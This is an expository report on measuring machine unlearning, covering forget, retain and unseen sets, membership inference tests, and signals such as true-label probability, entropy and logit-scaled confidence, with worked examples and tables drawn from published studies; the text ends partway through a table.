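# Confidence, entropy and output probability as measures of machine unlearning

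## Machine unlearning and how its success is judged

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing the influence of chosen training examples from a machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. The first motive for it was legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, and in February 2026 the European Data Protection Board counted this among the GDPR rights that people exercise most often. Removing a person's data from a trained neural network is much harder than deleting their row from a database, because each training example slightly changes many of the network's numerical parameters, and nobody yet has a reliable way to trace one person's contribution afterwards.

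France's data protection authority holds that erasure rights apply to the model as well as the training data, unless the model counts as anonymous. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) ranks retraining as the most effective remedy, with filters on the model's output as the fallback. It also lets a developer refuse a request when the cost is disproportionate, so a public figure who asks for erasure from a large language model may, in principle, be refused. However, *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem, cites legal scholars who think Article 17 does support a demand for full retraining. The survey also notes that a developer who uses a cheaper approximation has to verify that it worked, and that there is no standard way to do this.

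Privacy is no longer the only reason for unlearning. Developers also use it to deal with copyrighted works in the training data, or with dangerous material such as a scientific paper on designing new viruses. Others want to remove poisoned examples planted by an attacker, wrong labels, outdated records, or data that taught the model a harmful bias. These aims call for different results, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring unlearning.

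### Three data sets, three models

Evaluations of unlearning divide the data into the same three sets. The forget set contains the training examples whose influence should be removed. The retain set contains the rest of the training data, which the model may keep using. The unseen set contains examples that are comparable to the forget set but were never used in training. If the forget set contains only photographs of cats, for example, an unseen set of mixed animals is a poor match.

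This report also distinguishes three models. The original model is trained on both the forget set and the retain set. The unlearned model is the original model after an unlearning method has altered it. The retrained model is trained from scratch with the same procedure as the original, but on the retain set alone.

The retrained model serves as the reference because the forget set cannot have influenced it. However, retraining a large model for every deletion request would be very expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4 once. Some methods reduce the cost while still guaranteeing that the forget set has no influence. For example, a developer can split the training data into separate groups, train one model on each and combine their predictions, so that a deletion request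 means retraining only the model whose group held the example. This requires planning before training begins and enough data in each group to produce a decent model. Most methods for deep networks therefore adjust the original model's parameters to approximate the result of retraining. Few of these methods come with a guarantee that holds at scale, so they must be tested experimentally. Researchers typically retrain a small model, compare the unlearned model with it, and infer how the method would perform on models too large to retrain.

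Comparing the parameters of the unlearned and retrained models is a poor test of unlearning. Two networks can hold their parameters in a different order and still compute exactly the same function. Training also uses random starting values and a random order of examples, so retraining twice on the same data produces different parameters. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) also cites earlier theoretical work showing that training on two data sets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar parameters. Similar parameters therefore don't prove that the forgotten data's influence is gone. Evaluators mostly compare the models' outputs instead.

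Retraining is limited too, because it removes examples without guaranteeing anything about the model's output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who deletes every document containing a particular telephone number and retrains. The new model may still produce that number, because it has learned from other numbers what telephone numbers look like. The paper distinguishes removal, which concerns what went into the parameters, from suppression, which concerns what the model outputs, and neither guarantees the other.

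### How a model's output gives its training data away

An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label and predicts the label with the highest probability. During training, the model processes the same photographs many times, and each pass raises the probability of the correct label. A trained model may therefore give "cat" a probability of 99% for a photograph it was trained on and 85% for a similar one it wasn't. Someone who has a photograph and can query the model could use this difference to guess whether the photograph was in the training data, which is called a membership inference attack.

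Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* why identifying a model's training records can violate privacy. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person has the disease. They attacked classifiers that sorted retail customers by their purchases, using equal numbers of training records and outside records so that guessing would be right half the time. One classifier with 100 customer types labelled 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.9% of new ones. Of the records that the attack marked as training data, 93.5% were. A classifier with only two customer types labelled 98.4% of new records correctly, almost matching its accuracy on training records, and the share of marked records that were training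 data fell to 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

The gap between performance on old and new data is called overfitting, and it explains much of the leak but not all of it. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible but is not necessary. They built a malicious training procedure whose models generalised well and still revealed which examples they were trained on. Ordinary models that don't overfit can also leak information about a small subset of their training examples, a finding that *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) takes as its starting point.

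*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) reasonably argues that an inference threatens a person's privacy only if it is unequivocal, and that membership attacks rarely reach that degree of certainty. This weakens the case that the attacks are harmful in practice more than the case for using them to evaluate unlearning, because an evaluator does not need to be sure about any one photograph. If the model's outputs for forgotten photographs, as a group, still differ from its outputs for photographs that were never in the training data, then some influence of the forgotten photographs remains or the unlearning method itself introduced the difference.

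In membership inference for unlearning, the attacker tries to separate forgotten examples from unseen ones, rather than training examples from unseen ones as in ordinary membership inference. Hayes and colleagues set out the unlearning version as a formal game.

### Three standards of success

Researchers use at least three standards to decide whether unlearning worked, and they often move between them without saying so.

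The simplest criterion is that the model should get the forget-set examples wrong after unlearning. The usual measure is forget accuracy, the share of those examples that the model still labels correctly. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) states that an effective method should substantially reduce forget accuracy while accuracy on the retained data stays high. This expectation is reasonable there because the paper removes whole classes, and a model never trained on a label has no basis for predicting it. Failure is also the goal in bias removal, where Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error on the forget set because its labels record unwanted behaviour.

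A different standard is whether the unlearned model matches one retrained without the forget data. By this standard, low accuracy on the forget data is good only if the retrained model's accuracy is equally low. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the absolute gap between the two models' accuracies on that data as its main measure, and also compares their full output probabilities.

The third standard is indistinguishability, which requires that an observer who sees the model's outputs cannot tell forgotten examples from unseen ones. Evaluators test this with a membership inference attack, which should do no better than chance. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats attack scores near 50% as a sign of indistinguishability, but cautions that no collection of attacks can certify that the model leaks nothing.

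A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose an animal classifier was trained on many thousands of cat photographs, and the owner of 1,000 of them asks for their removal. The developer retrains the model without them. The retrained model still labels 90% of the 1,000 correctly, because it learned what cats look like from the remaining photographs. It does equally well on cat photographs that were never in the training data. Two unlearning methods produce two other models, A and B.

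| Model | Forgotten photos labelled correctly | Unseen cat photos labelled correctly | Average probability of "cat", forgotten photos | Average probability of "cat", unseen photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Unlearned A | 5% | 88% | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Unlearned B | 90% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.81 |

If success means failure on the forget set, model A scores far better than the retrained model, which counts as a failure. This is absurd for a deletion request, because the retrained model has never processed the photographs. Model A is also the easiest to expose, because it recognises nearly every cat except these. Anyone who submits one of the 1,000 photographs and gets "dog" back has good reason to suspect that the developer tampered with the model. Over-forgetting means pushing a model's behaviour on the forget set further than retraining would. When this makes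 the removed examples easier to pick out than before, it is called a Streisand effect, a term that *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) applied to forgetting that makes a sample more noticeable. CNIL warns that filters carry a similar risk, because a blacklist of people who objected can shift the statistics of the outputs and so help an attacker identify those people.

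Model B is harder to judge because its forget accuracy exactly equals the retrained model's. An evaluator who checked only that number would pass it, even though it gives "cat" a noticeably higher probability on the forgotten photographs than on unseen ones. A membership attack could detect that difference.

The standards are partly related. The retrained model has never seen the forget set, so an unlearned model that matched the retrained model in every respect would also behave the same on forgotten and unseen examples, provided the unseen examples are comparable. Kurmanji and colleagues use this to avoid retraining. They save a copy of the model after each round of unlearning, measure the final copy's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, and go back to the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

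Treating forgotten and unseen examples identically does not prove that a model has unlearned successfully. A ruined model that gives the same answer to every picture also treats them identically, but it is useless, so evaluators also report accuracy on the retain set and on test data. An attack that performs at chance level may only be weak. Hayes and colleagues found that attacks tailored to each example expose traces that the usual attacks miss. *Learning with Unlearning* likewise warns that chance-level scores do not by themselves prove success.

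### Whether suppression counts as unlearning

With language models, confusion over standards has led to a dispute over what "unlearning" means. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, so that the result is at least approximately indistinguishable from retraining without that set. Many methods now called unlearning instead lower the probability of particular phrases, train the model to refuse, overwrite one fact with another, or scramble the model's internal activity so that its answers on the target topic become uncertain.

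They object that the tests follow the loose usage. Many evaluations count a model as having forgotten when it stops producing the reference answer, so a model that refuses every question scores very well. The retrained model might score worse, because it can still give a partly correct answer from what it learned elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues add a case in which the absence of an answer does not show that the model has forgotten. A developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to unlearn them. The model now declines every question in that data set but remains better at mathematics in general. If the retrained model lacks that improvement, the traces still influence the unlearned model.

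They respond to several objections. One is that many products only need the model not to disclose something. They agree, but want this called something other than unlearning. Another is that retraining a frontier model is often impractical. They answer that a paper can state a proxy, such as the last version of the model saved before the disputed data was added. A harder objection is that the retrained model may not be what anyone wants. It can invent answers where it lacks evidence, or give the "forgotten" answer because the same fact appears in the retained data. They reply that unlearning does not guarantee that a model will be truthful or withhold an answer.

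The narrower definition of "unlearning" will probably not prevail, since the broad usage is well established and Bogen and colleagues already treat it as a fact of the field. The narrower definition also excludes the bias removal of Kurmanji and colleagues, which has a precise forget set and deliberately aims to forget more than retraining would. The demand that authors name a baseline is much harder to dismiss, because without one it is unclear whether a higher or lower score is better. For example, entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A method that scrambles the model's internals raises entropy on purpose, so a high reading counts as success. For a deletion request, the same reading may be a sign of over-forgetting.

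### What accuracy leaves out

Forget accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the correct label first, so a cat photograph counts the same whether "cat" received 51% or 99.9%. Other signals use more of the output. True-label probability is the probability the model gives to the correct label, top-class confidence is the probability of the top-ranked label, and entropy depends on the probabilities of all the labels. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) describes how an attacker can set a threshold on such a signal and classify everything on one side of it as a training example.

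Shokri and colleagues measured how much the extra information helps an attacker. On another 100-class purchase classifier, their attack was right 92% of the time when it received all the probabilities, 89% when it received only the top label and its probability, and 66% when it received the top label alone. An attacker could get about 66% by calling every correctly labelled record a training example. That rule is right about nearly all the training records but only 34% of unseen records, because the classifier labelled the other 66% correctly.

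Those experiments involved ordinary training rather than unlearning, but the same limitation of accuracy lets model B pass. Output probabilities are not conclusive either. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports models with low forget accuracy and low membership scores whose internal representations still held substantial recoverable information about the forget set. Measures based on outputs alone can also disagree. On the same examples, a model's forget accuracy may match that of a retrained model while its probabilities do not, or the reverse. The evaluator then has to work out which measure to believe, and whether the disagreement comes from a remaining trace of the data, damage done by the unlearning method, or the way the signal was computed.

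## Computing confidence, true-label probability and entropy

Evaluators compute different quantities from the same model output. Hayes and colleagues list earlier unlearning evaluations that relied on the loss, the probability of the correct label, the entropy, or all the output probabilities. The exact formula matters because these quantities can lead evaluators to opposite conclusions about the same photograph.

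The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each label, which researchers call a logit. A function named softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the raw score for label $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Every signal in this section is calculated from them. Below, $y$ is the correct label and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, so loss and entropy are measured in nats.

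### The formulas

True-label probability is $p_y$. It does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels, so the same value can occur whether the model's answer is right or wrong. For example, the model classifies a photograph with $p_y = 0.4$ correctly if two other labels have 0.3 each, but incorrectly if one other label has 0.6.

The loss, $-\ln p_y$, contains the same information as $p_y$ on a different scale, and training usually minimises it. The loss is more sensitive to changes in $p_y$ when $p_y$ is small. A fall in $p_y$ from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the loss by 0.69, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers it by only 0.01.

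Logit-scaled confidence is a third version of the same number:

$$\phi = \ln\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$$

This is the logarithm of the odds on the correct label. It equals zero when $p_y$ is one half, and it has no upper or lower limit.

Top-class confidence, $\max_k p_k$, does not depend on the correct label, so an evaluator can compute it even for a picture that belongs to none of the classifier's classes. It can still be very high for such a picture. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, trained a classifier to recognise dog breeds and gave it photographs of cats. An attack based on top-class confidence wrongly classified some of the cat photographs as training data. The classifier's average confidence on those photographs was 0.997.

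"Confidence" refers to two different quantities in this literature. Hintersdorf and colleagues study the highest probability in the model's output. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, use "prediction confidence" for the probability of the correct label, as does *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). The two quantities are equal when the model predicts the correct label, but can differ greatly when it doesn't.

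Entropy uses all the probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when the model spreads its probability evenly over $K$ labels. That maximum is 1.10 nats for three labels and 4.61 for a hundred, so raw entropies from classifiers with different numbers of labels are not comparable. Entropy does not depend on which label has which probability, so swapping the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" leaves it unchanged.

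The usual argument for entropy is that training pushes the model's output for each training example towards a single label, so low entropy suggests that the model has seen the example. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses this to infer which classes a developer has removed. The attack sorts each list of probabilities by size, divides the sorted lists into two clusters, and takes the cluster with the higher average entropy as the forgotten classes. The attack will fail if the unlearned model confidently assigns examples from the removed class to another label.

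Song and Mittal noticed the same weakness in entropy as a membership signal and designed a replacement, which they call modified entropy. They wanted a number that always falls as the correct label gains probability and always rises as any wrong label does. The ordinary entropy term $-p \ln p$ has neither property, because it rises until $p$ is about 0.37 and then falls again. Their formula is

$$M = -(1-p_y)\ln p_y \;-\; \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \ln(1-p_k)$$

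Modified entropy $M$ is 0 when the model gives the correct label probability 1, and infinite when it gives a wrong label probability 1. Unlike the loss, it also depends on how the model distributes probability among the wrong labels. With three labels and $p_y = 0.34$, the loss is 1.08 however the other two labels split the remaining 0.66. Modified entropy is 0.98 if they receive 0.33 each, and 1.39 if one receives 0.65 and the other 0.01.

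### Four outputs for one photograph

Suppose a classifier knows three labels, "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", and the photograph shows a cat. Here are four outputs it might give, with the probability of "cat" listed first:

- A = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)
- B = (0.01, 0.98, 0.01)
- C = (0.34, 0.33, 0.33)
- D = (0.60, 0.25, 0.15)

| Output | Correct? | True-label probability | Loss | Logit-scaled confidence | Top-class confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy |
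|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.0006 |
| B | No | 0.01 | 4.61 | −4.60 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 8.39 |
| C | Yes | 0.34 | 1.08 | −0.66 | 0.34 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| D | Yes | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

Accuracy counts only B as forgotten. It counts C as remembered, although the model is close to guessing and would answer wrongly if 0.01 of probability moved from "cat" to "dog".

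Entropy gives almost the opposite result. C's entropy is very close to the maximum for three labels, so an evaluator who expects high entropy after forgetting will count C as forgotten. The same evaluator will count B as remembered, because B has the same entropy as A: their lists contain the same three numbers in a different order. Top-class confidence has the same problem. An unlearning method that trains the model to label the forgotten cats as dogs could produce B for all of them, and neither entropy nor top-class confidence would change from the original model.

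Loss and modified entropy both rank the outputs A, D, C, B, from most to least familiar, but neither shows which output is right, because that depends on what the retrained model gives for the same photograph. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that a retrained image classifier was much more confident on photographs it had trained on than on unseen ones. A photograph that gave A in the original model may therefore give something like D in a model retrained without it. If it does, B and C both show over-forgetting, and B shows it much more conspicuously.

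D is only one possible output for an unseen example. Many unseen cats are easy to classify, and a good classifier will give A for them too.

### How much the missing label costs

Song and Mittal's experiments give an idea of how often outputs like B occur in ordinary classifiers. They used each signal to run membership attacks on models that had not undergone unlearning. The table gives the share of records on which each attack was right. Guessing would again be right half the time. The next section explains how to turn a signal into such an attack.

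| What the model classifies | Model's accuracy on unseen records | Attack using true-label probability | Attack using entropy | Attack using modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 83.0% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Shoppers, 100 types | 80.9% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| People's movements, 30 types | 60.7% | 76.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Hospital procedures, 100 types | 52.3% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.7% |

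Entropy does nearly as well as true-label probability on the first two models and much worse on the last two, probably because those two get 39% and 48% of their unseen records wrong (second column). Many of these errors can be confident, and confident errors have low entropy, so they are classed with the training data. This is a serious defect because errors on the forget set may be common by design after unlearning.

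Modified entropy beats plain entropy on all four datasets, as Song and Mittal say, but it hardly improves on true-label probability except on the movement data. An evaluator who has the correct labels loses little by using true-label probability, which is simpler.

The results for a defence called MemGuard are more worrying. MemGuard adds noise to a model's probabilities to confuse attackers but never changes the top-ranked label. On another version of the hospital model, it cut the entropy attack's accuracy from 66.6% to 54.6%, not far above guessing. The attack on true-label probability was still 74.1% accurate. An attack that simply called every record the model labelled correctly a training example was 74.2% accurate with or without MemGuard. Measuring only entropy would therefore have made the leak seem nearly closed.

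### Why logit scaling gives something like a bell curve

Some membership tests fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to a model's outputs and then calculate how likely a new value would be under it. This requires only a mean and a variance, which an evaluator can estimate from fairly few models. But a normal distribution usually fits true-label probabilities poorly, because they cannot exceed 1 and most of them are just below 1 in a well-trained classifier. A normal distribution centred on 0.99 would place much of its area above 1.

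The loss has the same problem in the opposite direction, with most values just above zero and a long tail of large ones. Logit scaling spreads out the values at both ends of the probability range. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 look almost identical on a chart, and their losses are all within about 0.01 of zero, but their logit-scaled values are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2.

The formula for softmax shows what the scaling recovers. Substituting it into $\phi$ gives

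$$\phi = z_y - \ln\sum_{k \ne y} e^{z_k}$$

The second term is a smoothed version of the highest raw score among the wrong labels. So $\phi$ is roughly the correct label's raw score minus the highest wrong label's, before softmax converts the scores to values between 0 and 1. These margins don't necessarily follow a bell curve, but *First Principles* compared the distributions for real image classifiers and found that only the logit-scaled values came close.

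The paper also measured how many training images an attack could identify, with and without logit scaling, while misidentifying only one in 1,000 unseen images as training images. An attack that adjusted its threshold to each image found 1.3% of the training images using the loss and 4.7% after logit scaling. With a single threshold for all images, the share rose from 0.0% to 0.1%. A small effect is expected in that case because $p_y$, the loss and $\phi$ put any set of outputs in the same order, and a single threshold depends only on the order. Logit scaling therefore matters mainly for per-example attacks, including the one Hayes and colleagues adapted to unlearning.

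When $p_y$ is extremely close to 1, a computer may round $1 - p_y$ to zero, whose logarithm is undefined. *First Principles* recommends computing $1 - p_y$ as the sum of the wrong labels' probabilities, which keeps the small digits but requires the full list of probabilities. If the raw scores are available, the paper instead recommends an even simpler margin, $z_y$ minus the highest other score.

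### Calibration, temperature and label smoothing

All these signals depend on how the developer trained the model and processed its output, as well as on what the model has seen. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. (Membership research also uses "calibration" in an unrelated sense. In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), it means correcting each example's score for how hard that example is.)

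Researchers disagree about whether overconfidence exposes training data or hides it. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) define a calibration error for a single example. Suppose a blurry photograph would truly be a cat 80% of the time, and models trained on it give "cat" a probability of 0.96 on average. The relative error is then (0.96 − 0.80) / 0.80, or 20%. They derive an upper limit on how much better than guessing an attacker can do, and this limit rises with the error. The limit falls when the labels are inherently uncertain or the training data are scarce, because both spread the model's probabilities more evenly across the classes.

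Hintersdorf and colleagues argue the opposite. An overconfident network also gives high confidence to pictures it has never seen, so the attacker keeps mistaking them for training data. They improved the calibration of their dog-breed classifier with label smoothing, which trains the model towards, say, 93% for the correct label instead of 100%. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 25% to 6%, and their entropy attack got stronger. The chance that it ranked a random training photograph as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one rose from 78% to 85%.

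These results conflict less than they seem to. In Zhu and colleagues' model, only networks trained on the example are overconfident about it, and the others are assumed to be right on average. Hintersdorf and colleagues' networks are overconfident about everything. In both cases, the attacker benefits from the difference between the outputs for seen and unseen examples, which overconfidence can widen or narrow. Hintersdorf and colleagues' figures also count against a general rule that calibration causes leaks. A second calibration technique, applied to the network's final layer after training, reduced the calibration gap just as much but left the attack unchanged at 78%.

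Temperature is the easiest of these effects to reproduce by hand. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a constant $T$ before softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order, so accuracy stays the same. With $T$ set to 4, output A changes from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to about (0.61, 0.19, 0.19). Its entropy becomes 0.94 nats, the same as that of D to two decimal places. A remembered photograph now looks like a typical unseen one, although nobody has removed anything from the model.

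*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested higher temperatures as a defence on classifiers of faces and clothing, and found that they made membership attacks less accurate. Hintersdorf and colleagues' results suggest that much of this protection is superficial. Raising the temperature cut their entropy attack from 78% to 61% and their top-class attack from 78% to 70%, but an attack that used the three highest probabilities together rose from 78% to 80%. The output still contained the membership information, but the two simpler attacks detected less of it. An attacker can also choose a temperature that widens the difference between members and non-members, as *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) does with the word probabilities of language models.

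A rise in entropy on the forget set is therefore weak evidence of unlearning on its own, because some methods may flatten a model's outputs on all inputs. Computing the same signal on unseen examples from the same model can check for this. At a temperature of 4, D also flattens, to about (0.40, 0.32, 0.28), so the remembered photograph still has a higher probability for "cat", at 0.61 against 0.40.

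Label smoothing can also distort comparisons with the retrained model. With three labels and a training target of 93% for the correct one, a photograph that the model has learned perfectly has an entropy of 0.30 nats instead of nearly zero. If a developer trains the original and retrained models with label smoothing but runs the unlearning method without it, the entropies will differ for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

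### What an average hides

Papers often report one average per data set, such as the mean entropy of the forget set, which can hide large differences between examples. When Hintersdorf and colleagues tested a dog classifier, their attack wrongly flagged 39% of the unseen dog photographs as training data. The model's top-class confidence averaged 0.998 on those photographs and 0.758 on the other 61%. The mean for all the unseen photographs is about 0.85, which describes neither group well. An unlearned model with a confidence of exactly 0.85 on every forgotten photograph would match that mean but be easy to detect.

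Different averages of the same quantity can rank two models in opposite orders. For example, one unlearned model might give every photograph in a forget set of 100 a true-label probability of 0.80, while another gives 0.99 to 80 of them and 0.04 to the other 20.

| | Mean true-label probability | Mean loss | Mean logit-scaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.39 |
| Second model | 0.80 | 0.65 | 3.04 |

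The two models have forgotten equally by mean probability. The second has forgotten more by mean loss, because the loss gives heavy weight to its 20 bad predictions. It has forgotten less by mean logit-scaled confidence, because that scale also gives extra weight to the 80 predictions near certainty. All three means are correct, but the second model has probably forgotten a fifth of the set far too well and the rest hardly at all, and a single mean doesn't show this.

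A histogram shows a split in the values as two separate humps. The most useful chart plots the forget set and the unseen set on the same axes, along with the retrained model's values for both if they are available. Logit-scaled confidence is a better choice for the horizontal axis than plain probability, which tends to put most of the photographs in the last bar.

A histogram of the whole forget set mixes easy photographs with hard ones. *First Principles* trained 1,024 models on random subsets of a standard image collection and plotted the losses of individual images, separating the models that had trained on the image from those that hadn't. Some images had a low loss even in models that hadn't trained on them, while others had a fairly high loss in models that had. A loss of 0.5 might therefore be normal for one photograph when it is absent from the training data and very unusual for another.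 Two histograms can match closely even if individual photographs have different losses in each.

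## Turning a signal into a membership test and reading its score

A pair of histograms can show that a model treats forgotten and unseen examples differently, but evaluators usually want one number to compare across methods. A membership test produces that number by turning the signal into a decision rule, such as "any photograph with an entropy below 0.2 was in the training data". The simplest tests are population attacks, which apply one rule to all examples. Evaluators build these attacks in two ways, which give similar-looking scores that measure different things.

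### Learning the rule from retained examples

In the first recipe, the evaluator doesn't use the forget set to work out the rule for identifying "members", the examples that were in the training data. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a version based on entropy.

1. Run the unlearned model on the retain set and on a test set of unseen examples, and compute the entropy of each output.
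2. Label the retain-set entropies "member" and the test-set entropies "non-member".
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the entropy. With a single number as input, this mostly means finding a cut-off below which an example counts as a member.
4. Apply the classifier to the forget set and report the share that it calls members.

Top-class confidence or true-label probability can replace entropy in step 1.

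The two groups in step 2 should be equally large or carry equal weight. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Suppose an evaluator uses 500 training images as the forget set and trains the attack on the other 49,500 and all 10,000 test images. A classifier that labels every image a member is then right 83% of the time, and it will label the whole forget set as members whatever the unlearning method did.

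This recipe measures how closely the forgotten examples resemble the retained ones, not whether they resemble unseen ones, so it can't detect over-forgetting by itself. The hypothetical model A from earlier labelled 5% of the forgotten cat photographs correctly, but 88% of the unseen ones. If the recipe counts every correctly labelled photograph as a member, it classifies only 5% of the forgotten photographs as members, which looks like excellent forgetting.

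### Comparing forgotten and unseen examples directly

The second recipe trains the classifier on the comparison that matters for a deletion request:

1. Choose an unseen set as large as the forget set, and compute the signal for both on the unlearned model.
2. Divide each set at random into two halves.
3. Train a classifier on the first halves to tell forgotten examples from unseen ones.
4. Count how often it is right on the held-back halves.
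5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

The held-back halves are essential because a flexible classifier can memorise which values came from which set. Even a single cut-off will look slightly better than guessing if the evaluator tests it on the examples used to choose it. On held-back examples, a classifier that has found no real difference should be right about half the time.

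Model A fails this test badly, despite its nearly ideal score from the first recipe. An attack that classifies a photograph as forgotten whenever the model mislabels it correctly classifies 95% of the forgotten photographs and 88% of the unseen ones, or 91.5% overall.

The type of classifier matters too. A single cut-off works if the forgotten examples all lie on the same side of the unseen ones. It works poorly if an unlearning method has pushed some forgotten examples well below most unseen ones and left others well above them. A small decision tree can detect this pattern by using two cut-offs.

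### Accuracy, AUC and rare false alarms

Attack accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. In the second recipe it depends on two other numbers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of forgotten examples that the attack flags as forgotten, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unseen examples that it flags by mistake. When the two sets are equally large,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

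For model A this is (1 + 0.95 − 0.12) / 2, which gives the same 91.5%.

Unlike accuracy, the AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on where the attack puts its cut-off. An evaluator moves the cut-off through every possible value, plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and measures the area under the curve. The area equals the chance that the attack rates a randomly chosen forgotten example as more like training data than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5.

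A lower AUC is better only down to 0.5. An AUC of 0.2 exposes the forget set as much as an AUC of 0.8 does, because an attacker can reverse the rule. Values below 0.5 are likely after over-forgetting, when the model gives the correct label less probability on forgotten examples than on unseen ones.

Both measures are averages, so a serious leak that affects only a few examples may barely change them. Suppose an attack tests 10,000 forgotten and 10,000 unseen photographs, and flags 100 of the forgotten ones and 10 of the unseen ones. Its accuracy is only 50.45%, but 91% of the photographs it flagged were forgotten ones, so the people in those 100 photographs have little protection. Evaluators therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which in this example is 1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *First Principles* used this measure when it counted the training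 images that an attack could identify with one false alarm per 1,000 unseen images.

A small unseen set is not enough to measure such a figure reliably. With 500 unseen examples, the lowest false-positive rate above zero is 0.2%, and a single unusual photograph determines the cut-off.

### Four ways to read one score

Suppose an evaluator applies the first recipe to 1,000 forgotten photographs. The classifier labels 600 of them as members with the unlearned model, compared with 970 with the original model and 800 with the retrained model. Researchers use at least four conventions to interpret such a result.

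| Convention | Score | Ideal score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share called non-members, higher is better | 40% | 100% | Far from ideal, but better than retraining (20%) |
| Share called members, lower is better | 60% | 0% | Far from ideal, but better than retraining (80%) |
| Closeness to 50% | 10 points away | 0 points | Fairly good, and better than retraining (30 points) |
| Closeness to the retrained model | 20 points away | 0 points | Too few members, a sign of over-forgetting |

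The first two conventions express the same result on scales that run in opposite directions, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will rank the methods in reverse order. The fourth conflicts with the other three. If running the unlearning method for longer reduces the number of members from 600 to 500, the score improves under the first three conventions and worsens under the fourth.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of forgotten examples that a confidence-based attack classifies as non-members. It treats a higher share as more successful removal, and its method reaches 0.99 on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The paper describes these examples as correctly identified non-members, but the original model did train on them, so "correctly" assumes that the unlearning worked.

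Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, interpret the score in the opposite direction, taking lower vulnerability of the forget set to membership attacks as a sign of better unlearning. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* uses a target score near 50%. That target makes sense for the second recipe, where 50% means the attack does no better than guessing, but it has no special meaning for the first, where the score is a share of the forget set and the right value could be almost anything.

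In *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply two of the conventions to the same figures. They removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images and measured the share of these forgotten images that an attack classified as members. They mark a lower share as better in their results tables, but in some tables they also give each method's distance from the retrained model.

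| Model | Share called members | Distance from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 86.92% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on the retained images | 92.00% | 5.08 points |
| Trained on random labels for the forgotten images | 74.21% | 12.71 points |

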